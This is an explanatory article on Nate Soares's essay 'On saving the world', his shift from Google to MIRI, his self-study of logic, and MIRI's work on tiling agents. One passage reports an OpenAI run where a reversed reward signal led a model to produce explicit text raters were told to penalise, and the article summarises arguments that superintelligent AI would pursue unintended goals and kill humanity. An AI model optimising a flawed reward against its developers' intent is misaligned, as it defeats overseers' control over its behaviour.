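# Nate Soares's "On saving the world" and the move from Google to MIRI

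## The essay, its author and the posts around it

*On saving the world* is an autobiographical essay by Nate Soares, who was a software engineer at Google when he published it on 30 January 2014. It appeared on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Soares recounts how he decided at fourteen to save the world, spent about nine years looking for better ways to organise society, and concluded in 2013 that the danger from advanced AI was more pressing. Two months after the essay came out, he was a full-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger of smarter-than-human AI. He is now MIRI's president.

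Soares was 24 or 25 at the time. He had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics and had programmed professionally since 2008. He writes in the essay that he is telling his story because people kept asking where his drive came from and how he had come to support MIRI's mission, and because he felt it would be almost dishonest to start on a new way of saving the world without acknowledging the old one. Most of the essay is about his old approach, and AI comes up only well past the halfway point.

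### MIRI and LessWrong in 2013

Soares changed direction because of existential risk and the intelligence explosion. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and the intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would rapidly become far more capable than people. By his own account, Soares had missed both ideas until he read the Sequences, a long series of LessWrong essays on reasoning in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also argues that AI is dangerous.

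In *2013 in Review*, MIRI described LessWrong as its own website and counted the Sequences among its past public outreach. Many of Soares's first readers would therefore have already known the argument about AI, which may be why he doesn't explain the intelligence explosion in the essay.

MIRI was small and changing. Yudkowsky had worked there alone from 2000 to 2004, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. From about 2006, most of its effort went into outreach. *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI, 2013) announced the new name in January 2013, just after MIRI had handed over its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. Its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

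That April, MIRI (2013) said in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for an AI that can keep improving itself while keeping humane values. One problem in this area is how a system that rewrites its own code can trust the reasoning of its next version. MIRI preferred mathematics partly because mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting the institute's views about AI.

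MIRI did not promise jobs. It had limited money for new researchers and thought small workshops, at roughly $5,000 each, were a cheaper way to learn how to produce this kind of research. By the end of 2013 it had held five workshops with 35 researchers in all. Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff, and MIRI expected to hire two of the workshop participants in the first half of 2014. Soares turned out to be one of them. He had come to MIRI through the Sequences, just as it was cutting back on outreach and looking for people who could do mathematics.

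### The five posts of January 2014

The essay is the last of five LessWrong posts that Soares wrote about his own productivity. He explains in its opening lines that one post covers what he achieved, three cover how, and the final one covers why.

1. *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (early January). Soares reports what he achieved: a little under 500 hours of self-taught mathematics, followed by a useful contribution at a MIRI workshop. He also gives his weekly schedule, his study methods, and the effects on his job, friendships and health.
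2. *Habitual Productivity* (9 January). Soares attributes much of his output to a habit of spending about five days in seven on something constructive. The habit grew out of a dislike of unproductive activity that he traces to childhood, and he admits that it was not particularly pleasant to live with.
3. *Deregulating Distraction, Moving Towards the Goal, and Level Hopping* (12 January). Here he offers two techniques for avoiding akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best, and one for being especially productive. He denies having unusual willpower and claims only a knack for staying out of situations that call for it.
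4. *Dark Arts of Rationality* (later in January). Soares defends productivity tools that look irrational, such as deliberate inconsistency, walling off some beliefs from others, and changing one's ultimate goals.
5. *On saving the world* (30 January). Soares explains where the motivation came from.

Soares wrote an earlier post, *On learning difficult things*, in the middle of his studies. It covers some of the same ground but is not part of the series. He later copied all six posts to his blog, Minding Our Way. In a 2015 question-and-answer session, *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he said that he often wrote on the blog about personal growth and "mindhacking", the deliberate reshaping of one's mental habits.

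The essay has 240 points from LessWrong readers' votes, more than the posts on technique about distraction (104) and habit (95). Commenters said little about careers in AI safety. Several wrote that they too had taken religion more seriously as children than the adults did, and a long part of the discussion is about the United States constitution and limits on campaign spending. LessWrong authors were still linking to the essay in March 2026.

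### When Soares left Google

Soares wrote *On saving the world* before he left Google to work on AI risk, though it is easy to mistake the essay for an account of that move. It describes how he changed causes, and at the end he is still studying in his spare time. He mentions his employer once, in a parenthesis: "I'm a software engineer at Google".

The misunderstanding predates the essay. In early January, when Soares announced in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that MIRI had invited him to become a research associate, a reader assumed he was giving up a Google salary and asked how he had weighed that against staying and donating the money. Soares replied that the position was not full-time and that he would do the research on top of his day job. Another commenter explained that MIRI's research associates were unpaid collaborators, not staff. Soares then added a note to the post: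 "I will be retaining my day job and continuing to donate."

The essay contains only a partial answer to the reader's question. Soares writes that he had been terrified of being useful only through earning to give, which means keeping a well-paid job in order to donate to a cause instead of working on it directly. He says he would have done it anyway. He was evidently hoping to do direct work, but the essay doesn't include how he compared the two options when MIRI offered him a job. There are also no reasons in the notes that record the job, which are two single-sentence additions to *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, one for each new position.

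The main dates are as follows:

- **July 2013:** Soares comes to agree with MIRI's conclusions about AI, after many months of reading and reconsideration.
- **11 August to 12 December 2013:** He studies mathematics around his job at Google, starts donating to MIRI, and then attends its December workshop.
- **January 2014:** MIRI invites him to become a research associate, and he publishes the five posts.
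- **13 March 2014:** MIRI (2014), in *Recent Hires at MIRI*, names him as a new member of the team.
- **1 April 2014:** He is a full-time researcher at MIRI.
- **1 June 2015:** He becomes executive director.

The added note is worded differently in the blog copy of *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, where Soares wrote that he became a full-time research fellow "about a month later" and executive director fourteen months after that. A month after the invitation would be early February, not April. But fourteen months before 1 June 2015, when he became executive director, is 1 April 2014. This supports the LessWrong date, so "about a month" is probably imprecise. It may refer to the job offer. In *Introductions*, a post on MIRI's blog, Soares (2015) wrote that the offer came soon after the December workshop. An offer in the winter and a start in April would also fit MIRI's announcement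 in March.

### The disclaimer and the invitation

Soares warns readers at the start of the essay that they will find "no suggestions, no techniques to emulate, no new ideas to ponder". He calls it a coming-of-age story, hopes that some will find it inspiring, and asks readers to learn from his mistakes. The first post in the series, *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, had openly invited readers to follow his example. One of his stated aims there was to "perhaps inspire others to follow my path", and he introduced his closing advice by congratulating anyone who wanted to do so. He told them that there was no magic to it, and that with the right material, the exercises and some writing in their own words, they could learn the relevant mathematics in a reasonable amount of time.

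The two statements are compatible because Soares recommends his method of study but not the psychology behind it. Even for the method, he cautions that he is a single case and that what worked for him may not work for others. In *Habitual Productivity* he describes, in a deliberately dry tone, how a person might learn to hate fun, then lists side effects such as guilt and a tendency to take books to live concerts, and strongly advises readers to find a healthier route. He goes further in a note added later to *Dark Arts of Rationality*, where he disclaims the whole post and asserts that the same benefits are available without compromising one's beliefs.

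The essay is still less neutral than its disclaimer suggests. Near the end, Soares calls on others to join in, arguing that if one person has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, "there had better be a million people trying". He offers no technique there, but a reader who also read the first post would come away with both a reason to attempt the same path and instructions for doing so.

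### Soares at MIRI and in public

Soares spent fourteen months as a researcher before he took over the institute. In *Introductions* he counted a dozen papers from that period, half of them as primary author, and a guide for students who wanted to enter the field. In an update under his old LessWrong post, written at about the one-year mark, he also counted twelve papers, but nine as primary author. The sources do not explain the difference. Either way, he produced a lot for someone who had been a full-time programmer until the spring of 2014.

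Luke Muehlhauser left the executive directorship to join the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser (2015) reports in *June 2015 Newsletter* that the board backed Soares unanimously. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares told LessWrong readers that their community had played a key role in the institute's history, and that he hoped to keep their support as MIRI moved towards the mainstream.

He held the post for eight years. In 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had long run the organisation day to day, became chief executive, and Soares moved to the new role of president, where he continued to help set strategy. In MIRI's announcement of the change, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that growing public awareness of AI was opening political possibilities that Bourgon was better placed to use. MIRI's *Our Team* page credits Soares as primary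 author of most of its technical agenda on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should make decisions and how it can trust its own reasoning and its successors.

Soares reached a much larger audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller he wrote with Yudkowsky. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would acquire goals its makers never intended, and would almost certainly end human life. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, Soares discussed how the United States, China and other countries should act together to prevent such a system.

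By October 2026, Soares publicly said that humans would more likely than not be gone within ten years. Asked about those odds on another podcast, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, an article for Fortune. He added that he did not think the outcome was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it.

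He also said he had not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for a decade. The headline emphasizes this, but the account dates from his time at Google, and employees normally stop paying into an employer's plan when they leave. His statement that he does not save for retirement at all is better evidence that he acts on his forecast.

The same interview also covered Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and Gioino reports that Soares suggested Coxon consider staying to organise colleagues instead. Coxon quit anyway, and Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon had not taken his advice.

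## How Soares came to put AI risk first

Soares grew up Catholic in a village of about 1,200 people. On his eighth birthday, he asked his priest how he could reaffirm his faith and do something for God. He recalls in *On saving the world* that he gave away some of his allowance and made a public confession at the next mass. The adults made a fuss over him, and he was confused to learn that what he had done was rare. They believed the creator of the universe had told them what to do, yet they sang hymns once a week and gave money to rebuild the church while people elsewhere were sick and dying.

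It did not occur to Soares that the adults might not share his faith, so he concluded that many people hold beliefs they are unwilling to act on. He calls this his first encounter with civilizational inadequacy, the claim that society leaves important, solvable problems unsolved because nobody competent is handling them. He kept this distrust after his faith faded.

### Government and the resolve at fourteen

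At the end of ninth grade Soares learned how the United States government works. He had been programming for about a year and a half, and had come to admire designs that leave no room for arbitrary choices. He had assumed that very clever people had designed the government carefully, but it looked to him like a clumsy arrangement full of loopholes. He expected the fixes that seemed obvious to a ninth-grader to backfire, so the first reform he imagined was a way to test many reforms in parallel and adopt the ones that worked. His classmates memorised the system for the exam, and the adults argued about who should hold power within it but never about changing it. He decided that disease, injustice and death were not necessary evils but products of neglect.

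This inference has a gap, because a system can work badly even if capable people worked hard on it. Several commenters on the essay made this point about the constitution. One wrote that its framers had studied the loopholes in earlier systems, and required a census every ten years because England had "rotten boroughs", districts that kept their seat in Parliament with hardly any inhabitants left. The framers still did not foresee gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries for party advantage. A commenter also suggested that the states were supposed to be the parallel tests Soares had found missing. What Soares saw at fourteen was therefore evidence of a flawed system, but only weak evidence that nobody competent had tried. The difference matters because he later applied the belief to AI, where it was one of his main premises.

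Soares resolved to save the world without believing that he would succeed. He thought he would probably struggle for decades and end up bitter. But he reasoned that if everyone who had come as far as him gave up because success seemed impossible, the rare person who could succeed would never try.

### The search for an ideal society

In 2005 a teacher gave Soares *Ishmael*, a novel whose author also wanted to save the world. Soares came to disagree with most of its ideas, but it led him to ask what sort of world he was aiming for. He now wanted to work out an ideal social structure for reformers to work towards, instead of repairing the government. He knew that no single system would suit everyone and that he would make mistakes, so he looked for a "meta-structure", an imperfect system with a built-in tendency to improve.

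Soares had no way to test his designs. Several times he settled on an idea, thought about it for months, declared it perfect, and then found a fatal flaw. Eventually he noticed that the flaws had usually been visible in advance and that he had been explaining them away. He began to watch his own reasoning closely and to follow up small doubts sooner. He did not think to read what others had written about reasoning better, which he attributes partly to arrogance.

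During these years he decided against mathematics. He thought saving the world would take charisma, political connections and knowledge of how governments work, so he went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science. He added computer science because he loved it and it would earn him a living. His high school had been too small to teach economics, and he didn't know the field existed. In a required introductory course, he found that economics covered what he had expected political science to cover, so he switched to it.

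Soares writes that most people he explained his ideas to found no flaw in them. They got stuck three or four points before the interesting part, heard an attack on their political side, or said that ideals were pointless because nobody could achieve them. He describes himself as on the far side of an inferential gap, meaning that his listeners had to accept too many unfamiliar steps before his conclusion could make sense. He became careful about whom he told. A few friends who knew some economics could follow him, and they did find errors.

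This diagnosis is uncertain, because an author whose ideas are wrong could have much the same experience. Readers cannot tell which it was, because *On saving the world* leaves the ideas out. Soares says the gap is too wide. When commenters asked for a short list of his conclusions, he said only that interested people could write to him privately, with no guarantees. One replied that such a list might well be true, but that they had already ruled out its being true, important and new all at once. Soares did give a hint elsewhere in the thread, where he said he had wanted to persuade people to repeat what the American founders did, but regularly, on a small scale, and preferably without tying each system to a territory.

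He tried three technology startups. Two failed, and he and his partners closed the third because they expected to earn less from it than an ordinary industry salary. In the evenings, after his programming job, he worked on two projects, neither of which he finished. One was a book proposing cheap, simple changes to government, the first in a planned series of increasingly radical books. The other was a website, simplifience, meant to teach clearer thinking to the readers he would later need.

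### The Sequences and the restart

While researching the website, Soares kept coming across articles from Yudkowsky's Sequences on LessWrong that made his points better than he did. For a long time he read only the ones about ideas he already had, and it never occurred to him that Yudkowsky might have a cause of his own, let alone a more pressing one.

Soares says he finally paid attention, more than anything else, because he saw Yudkowsky facing a difficulty he knew himself. Yudkowsky was covering subjects that looked irrelevant so that readers would not reject his main idea out of hand, but readers were still dropping out to argue about points two or three steps short of it. That shared difficulty was a good reason to read Yudkowsky carefully, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

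One commenter summarised the argument about AI in a few steps, "just for fun". An intelligence explosion would make an AI far more powerful than people. An agent's capability does not determine its goals, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Human values are a tiny part of all the goals an agent could have, so even a small error in giving them to such an AI would be catastrophic. The last step is that such an AI is coming fairly soon.

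Most of this fit what Soares already believed. He thought little could hold back a strong intelligence, and he was convinced that society would not deal with the problem unprompted. He had vaguely supposed an AI would seek out good values, but as a moral relativist he gave up that idea easily. He accepted that AI was more urgent than his own project, and writes that this was like having ten years' worth of wind knocked out of him.

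He was more shaken by what the discovery implied about his own judgment. In nearly a decade he had never asked whether designing better social systems was the best way to improve the world, and existential risk had never crossed his mind. If he had missed something that large once, he could do it again. So he tried to return to a neutral position and reason from the beginning, and he lists the errors he was watching for:

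- **A persuasive story.** Each added detail makes an account more vivid but less probable, since every detail has to be true. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the detailed version more likely the conjunction fallacy.
- **Huge stakes.** An argument can make almost any action look worthwhile by attaching an enormous payoff to a tiny probability. The philosophical name for this is Pascal's mugging.
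- **Trust in his own model.** Soares did not want to rely too much on the "inside view", a forecast built from one's own detailed picture of how something works.
- **The author who raised the issue.** He had learned of AI risk from Yudkowsky and knew that this biased him towards Yudkowsky's view.
- **The second big problem.** He did not want to seize on AI merely because it was larger than the problem he had started with.

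He read a lot and weighed the evidence over many months, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

### How much the restart shows

Soares names sensible safeguards but doesn't show how he applied them. He doesn't say what he read, which other risks he compared with AI, how likely he thought a catastrophe was, or what would have changed his mind. He ended up agreeing with the author he had worried about favouring, as he would have after either a careful review of a sound argument or a review that failed to remove his bias.

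Soares's replies to commenters on *On saving the world* give better evidence. One commenter suggested that he could still do a lot of good through government reform, even if AI was the larger problem. Soares answered that he had badly wanted this to be true, but that most of the skills he had built up would transfer to other work, and that he lacked the powerful friends and political influence that would have given him an advantage in reform. He had also treated MIRI's December workshop as a trial run. If he had been no use at the mathematics, he would have donated to the AI cause and spent his time on reform.

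These replies count in his favour. He was reasoning against his own preference and nine years of invested effort, and he had set a test he could have failed. However, the workshop tested his ability to do the research and could not show whether AI was as dangerous as MIRI thought.

Another commenter asked how his two goals affected each other, since better coordination in society might be the surest protection against existential risk if most of that risk lies far in the future. Soares replied that timing was part of his reasoning. He thought replacing today's social systems would take decades or centuries even if all went well, and he expected advanced AI on the same timescale. If he had thought AI was millennia away, he would have stayed with social reform. He added that a Friendly AI would, on some definitions of "friendly", solve the coordination problems as well. The much shorter timescale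 he gave in 2026 would strengthen the case against slow social reform.

The commenter replied that a society that coordinates well should also be more likely to build AI safely, so social reform helps with AI safety as much as AI research helps with reform. The commenter added that early research might do harm, because it is hard to make future AI safer without also bringing it closer. Soares did not answer this second point in the thread. The two also disagreed about when an hour of AI research had become worth more than an hour of social reform. Soares found the question strange but guessed about 1850, so that a Friendly AI design would be ready as soon as anyone could build a computer. The commenter distrusted any date before about 1965 and was not sure the moment had come even by 2014.

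The reasoning above compares AI only with government reform. Soares wrote that he had been blind to every existential risk, so a full restart would also have meant ranking AI against the others, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Neither the essay nor his replies include that comparison.

Not everyone who agreed about AI chose to work on it. One commenter, who had found MIRI more than ten years earlier and contributed to it, had recently moved to designing political systems, the field Soares was leaving. The commenter still considered MIRI's work to be of paramount importance, and attributed the move to a degree of laziness and a wish not to stake everything on one effort.

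### The one-in-a-million argument

Near the end of *On saving the world*, Soares argues that if one person's chance of saving the world is one in a million, a million people should try. A commenter calculated the chance that at least one of them would succeed. If each of *n* people succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which comes to 63.2% for a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Reaching 99% would take 4.6 million people, and 99.99% would take 9.2 million. The commenter added that the attempts could not really be independent.

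The formula also implies that each additional person adds less than the one before, so the argument is strongest when very few people are trying. The first person adds one chance in a million, someone who joins a million others adds about 0.37 in a million, and someone who joins 4.6 million adds about 0.01 in a million.

At fourteen, Soares reasoned slightly differently. He imagined that one person in a million is able to succeed and that nobody knows who it is. If a group of a million includes exactly one such person and everyone tries, success is certain. In the later version, everyone has the same small chance, so all million can fail.

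Three changes to the assumptions make a large difference. The first is correlation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone shares a mistaken assumption and fails, and that otherwise each person has a ten-in-a-million chance of success. Each person's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance that anyone succeeds can't exceed 10%, however many people try. The second is duplication. If ten people work on each idea, a million people make only 100,000 separate attempts. The third is harm. Each person might be as likely to cause an irreversible disaster as to succeed, and a single disaster might cancel any success.

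| Assumption | Chance of success with 1 million people | With 4.6 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63% | 99% |
| Nine chances in ten of a shared fatal mistake | 10% | 10% |
| Ten people on each separate attempt | 9.5% | 37% |
| Disaster as likely as success | 23% | 1% |

In the case with disasters, the chance of success peaks at 25% with about 693,000 people, and each additional person lowers it. The result depends heavily on how likely disasters are. If a disaster were a tenth as likely as a success, a million people would have a 57% chance of success.

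Soares's slogan therefore holds only for people who try different things and are unlikely to do damage. Correlated efforts are a particular concern among people who, like him, learned about AI risk from one series of essays, because they probably share its mistakes as well as its insights. The argument also doesn't establish how much of their life each of the million people should spend trying.

### Objections to trying to save the world

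The commenter who most admired the line about a million people was also frightened by idealism. As a child, this person had read about communism and thought it ought to work, and would probably have devoted time and effort to it if born early enough. Being no cleverer than the people who did, the commenter preferred small improvements, which carry less risk of "something really awful". The commenter also trusted society to muddle along as it always had, but admitted that recent changes in the world gave some reason to doubt that it would.

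Others replied that communism also shows how much an idea can do, and that its failure was partly foreseeable, so the lesson is to design societies for people as they are. Soares had made similar points in the essay. He took the *Communist Manifesto* as proof that a text can change the world, and dismissed communism because it needs people to overcome greed and apathy. But a reformer with a bad design could say all this with equal confidence, and Soares had repeatedly called his own designs perfect before finding the flaw. His preference for small, repeated experiments is a better answer, since a failed experiment would hurt fewer people. The warning applies less directly to mathematical research on AI, which imposes no social system on anyone. The danger of that research, as his other critic argued, is that it could bring dangerous AI closer.

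Another objection concerned the line "We hold the entire future of the universe in our hands", which Soares offers as sufficient justification for his drive. One reader called it too much justification, arguing that we should suspect any argument implying that we are among the very few beings, perhaps one in 10^80, who live at the start of a civilisation that will fill the cosmos. This reader thought it more likely that something unknown prevents such expansion. Another commenter replied that ordinary evidence can overcome odds of that size, because any particular sequence of 266 coin flips is about as improbable, yet people who saw one would believe it had happened. The first reader answered that a random sequence is what one expects from flipping coins, whereas living at the start of everything is like getting 266 heads. The dispute affects how large the stakes are, but not the simpler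 concern that an AI catastrophe would kill the people alive now.

Some readers objected to Soares's tone. When one called the post uncomfortably arrogant, he replied that he had described his past views as he held them at the time, did not necessarily endorse them, and had been far too arrogant in 2005.

Whether it is arrogant to take on a problem oneself depends on who else is dealing with it. *My Most Costly Delusion*, in which Ihor Kendiukhov links to Soares's essay, opens with two comparisons on this theme (LessWrong, 2026, notes to the audio version). Running into a burning house is insane if professional firefighters will arrive in two or three minutes, but the calculation changes if the nearest crew is three hours away, drunk and unfit. The second comparison is a child in a happy, intelligent family who becomes convinced that the money will run out, ignores his parents' reassurances,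 and sets out to fix things by day trading.

At fourteen, Soares was in some ways close to the child. He had judged the adults incompetent from a church congregation and a school lesson. By 2013 he had a better case for the fire, since MIRI had only one full-time researcher. Another post by Kendiukhov, published three days earlier, argues that humanity's response to advanced AI may be extremely incompetent. LessWrong gives some of its examples, including a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal in a training run. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark down, and the staff, who were asleep, noticed only when the run had finished. Such incidents show that leading companies make crude mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about whether one more volunteer would do better.

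In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns against building superintelligence, writes that it is easy to feel that saving the world is her job and that she would manage it if she only held on tighter. This feels like compassion and duty, she writes, "but it's actually a delusion of omnipotence", and it turns every day without victory into a personal failure. She continues the work because she wants to protect people, and tries to do only the next right thing. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same criticism of "heroic responsibility", the belief that there must be some way to fix the problem single-handedly. It suggests that many people each contribute a small part instead.

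Soares never claimed omnipotence. He expected to fail, and his argument calls for a million people. But his account of those nine years includes much of what Elmore describes. He mentions cycles of guilt about being unproductive, followed by lingering depression, and swings between firm idealism and the conviction that his goals were a comfortable fantasy. He feared he was only pretending to try, because a clever person who was really trying would surely have found powerful allies. At one point he burned out and gave up the idea for a year. He studied abroad and reached a healthier state of mind before returning to it. So he could think his chances were small and still feel responsible for the result.

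He also writes that he was no zealot. He treated the project like an odd hobby in an otherwise normal life, and most of his friends knew nothing about it. This kept it from taking over his life but left him with few people to talk to. *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, a LessWrong post about people who worry about AI, suggests that the hurt of being ignored can make small groups hostile to the rest of the world and slow to trust newcomers. Soares had been ignored about government rather than AI, but he too had responded by confiding in very few people.

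Switching to AI risk relieved some of this. MIRI had already spent years explaining its ideas and finding people who accepted them, so Soares felt that he had skipped ahead ten years. Instead of persuading the public, he now had to learn logic and decision theory from textbooks, and for the first time he could measure his progress.

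## From five months of study to a research job

Soares had never formally studied mathematical logic when he started preparing for MIRI's research in August 2013. By April 2014, MIRI employed him full-time to do that research. In between, he spent a little under 500 hours studying textbooks and papers. That figure can mislead readers who don't know what he had learned earlier, and study alone did not get him the job.

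### What he knew beforehand

At school, Soares worked two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics and won some regional competitions. His degree, in computer science, covered algorithms, data structures and discrete mathematics. Outside the computer science department, he took two mathematics courses, multivariable calculus and real analysis, which is the rigorous theory behind calculus.

In 2008 he also taught himself Haskell, a programming language with close links to logic, and began exploring type theory and category theory, which influenced its design. In 2011 he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference and the limits of formal proof. These hobbies were close to MIRI's work on how a formal system can reason about itself. Soares acknowledges in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that he did not start from scratch. He needed the 500 hours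 to add logic to a strong technical education and more than ten years of programming.

### Seven books and two papers

Soares studied from 11 August to 12 December 2013. He read seven textbooks and finished five of them.

| Book | Subject | Amount read |
|---|---|---|
| *Heuristics and Biases* | Systematic errors in human judgement | All |
| *Cognitive Science* | How minds process information | All |
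| *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | Mathematical structures and the maps between them | All |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | Sets, the usual foundation of mathematics | All |
| *Model Theory* | How formal statements relate to the structures that make them true | First half |
| *Computability and Logic* | What computers can calculate and formal systems can prove | All |
| *The Logic of Provability* | What a formal system can prove about its own proofs | First half |

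He later decided that the first two had little to do with MIRI's research, although *Heuristics and Biases* was useful to him personally. His mathematical preparation therefore came from five books, three of which he finished. He also studied several of MIRI's papers and published summaries of two, one on probabilistic logic and one on AI systems that build their own successors.

He estimates that he studied 30 to 40 hours a week, except in November, when he was also writing a novel for National Novel Writing Month and managed 5 to 15. With about 13 weeks outside November and four within it, the total should be between 420 and 600 hours. His own estimate of the total is slightly below the middle of that range, which is plausible given that he also went camping in September and spent four days with friends in October.

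His daily routine gives a similar result. On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three to four hours in the evening. On a weekend day he studied 8 to 12 hours, on and off. He tried to keep one weekday evening and one weekend day free for friends, which leaves 30 to 38 hours of study a week. All these numbers are his own estimates, so their agreement suggests that his account is consistent but can't confirm that it is accurate.

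It is also unclear whether the 500 hours are time Soares set aside or time he actually studied. About ten weeks in, Soares (2013) wrote in *On learning difficult things* that he was spending only 30–50% of the time he set aside for *Model Theory* actually studying, compared with perhaps 80% usually. If the 500 hours include the lost time, he learned the material in fewer hours of real work, but anyone copying his timetable would still have to set aside all 500.

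### How he studied

The method was conventional:

1. He read a chapter and did the exercises, skipping those he found tedious if he was sure he knew the material.
2. He put a hard exercise aside and came back to it later.
3. If he was still stuck, he restated the problem and everything relevant to it in his own words.
4. If that failed too, he had at least located his confusion, and could ask a precise question on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website.
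5. When he finished a book he started the next one immediately. He usually drafted a review of the old book on the following Sunday, then edited it on weekday mornings and studied the new book in the evenings until the review was ready to publish.

*Model Theory* was much harder than the books before it. It was the first textbook in which Soares had read a whole chapter and understood nothing, and he needed about three passes through each chapter. On the first, he looked up unfamiliar terms and checked each proof line by line, which left him believing the results without understanding them. On the second, he worked out what the theorems meant. On the third, he saw why anyone would want to prove those particular theorems, and the next chapter began to look like a natural continuation.

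Soares sometimes could not do the exercises even after rereading a chapter. It helped to explain the chapter in a text file on his computer, sketching the proofs in his own words and writing down why each idea mattered. He reports that this often turned problems from "unapproachable" to "easy". Writing these explanations, and summaries of the research papers, also showed him where he only thought he had learned something.

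Soares caused part of the difficulty himself by starting *Model Theory* overconfident, without first working through a textbook on formal logic. When he read one afterwards, he found it very easy. He later advised people with a similar background to start with *Naïve Set Theory*, then read *Computability and Logic*, and then only the first two chapters of *Model Theory*.

His main recommendation in *On learning difficult things* is to study with a friend, which he had not managed to do himself. When he wrote this, nobody in his immediate circle had the time or patience to read along with him. He lost hours to trivial errors, such as misreading a symbol or misremembering a definition, that someone looking over his shoulder could have corrected in seconds. The friend would not need to know more than he did, as long as the two of them made different mistakes. Stack Exchange was a poor substitute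 because he had to explain the context before he could ask, and he felt foolish asking simple questions. He usually reread everything instead, which took even longer.

### What it cost and what made it possible

Soares kept his job at Google throughout, but had less focus for it, and his performance fell, in his words, from "exemplary" to "good". He was unwilling to let that continue for long, and planned to slow down after the workshop.

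He also felt more stress than usual. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, which he had never done before. On some days exhaustion made him obstinate, usually just before a planned break. While studying *Model Theory*, he sometimes felt wide awake but could not follow a simple proof that was clear after a rest. The worst weeks came before the workshop, when he worried that he would know too little and make a fool of himself. He couldn't tell whether the strain had built up over time or came from the circumstances of those weeks.

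His schedule stayed much the same as it had been for years. He studied during the evenings and weekends he had been spending on side projects, most of which he now dropped. He slept about seven and a half hours a night and still played games with friends. The main change was intensity, since three hours of learning logic as fast as possible is far more tiring than three hours of tinkering with code.

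Several circumstances helped. He had his Google salary, so his income never depended on the outcome, and his good record at work gave him room to do slightly worse. He lived with two close friends, so he had company even on days he spent studying alone in his room. He had warned his friends that he would be tense and tired, and they got him to stop studying when he needed a break. He advises others to tell people what they are doing, partly for this support and partly because a public goal is harder to abandon.

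### The December workshop

MIRI held its sixth workshop on logic, probability and reflection in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December 2013. It invited Soares for the first two days, with the option of staying if things went well, and they did.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists thirteen participants, including the mathematician John Baez. Most were from universities, including Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and Soares was one of two from Google. He reports that he checked his understanding against the other participants' and found he had retained the material well. This was a harder test than any he could have set himself at home, but his own account is the only evidence we have for the result.

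Participants wrote up their findings during the workshop and in the days just after. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) includes one report by Soares, "Fallenstein's Monster". He says he helped Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher at the University of Bristol, discover this result.

### Tiling agents and Fallenstein's Monster

The result concerns tiling agents, which Yudkowsky (2016) defines in *Tiling agents theory* as self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a plane. The problem is how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep its goals.

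One approach is to let an agent act only when it has proved, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. The agent might try to justify building a successor that follows the same rule by reasoning that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe, so those actions will be safe. Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, explains why this reasoning fails. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" about itself for every statement *S*. The agent therefore cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

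Marcello Herreshoff had found a partial way round it, which he and Yudkowsky described in the tiling agents paper that Soares had summarised. It uses an infinite sequence of systems, *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, in which each system trusts the next one instead of itself. The systems are consistent, but they also prove some false statements. The workshop produced an explanation, called the procrastination paradox:

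- Each agent in a series wants someone to press a button eventually, and will press it only if it cannot prove that a later agent will.
- The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone presses it later.
- Since it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, and does nothing.
- Every later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

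The remedy is a weaker form of trust, in which each system proves only that the next one is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself. This is enough to trust the next system's proofs of statements of the form "for every *x*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. If such a statement were false, the next system could verify a counterexample by calculation. If it had also proved the statement, it would contradict itself. So if the next system is consistent, any such statement it proves is true. "The world is not destroyed before time *n*" can take this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" cannot, because no single case would show it to be false.

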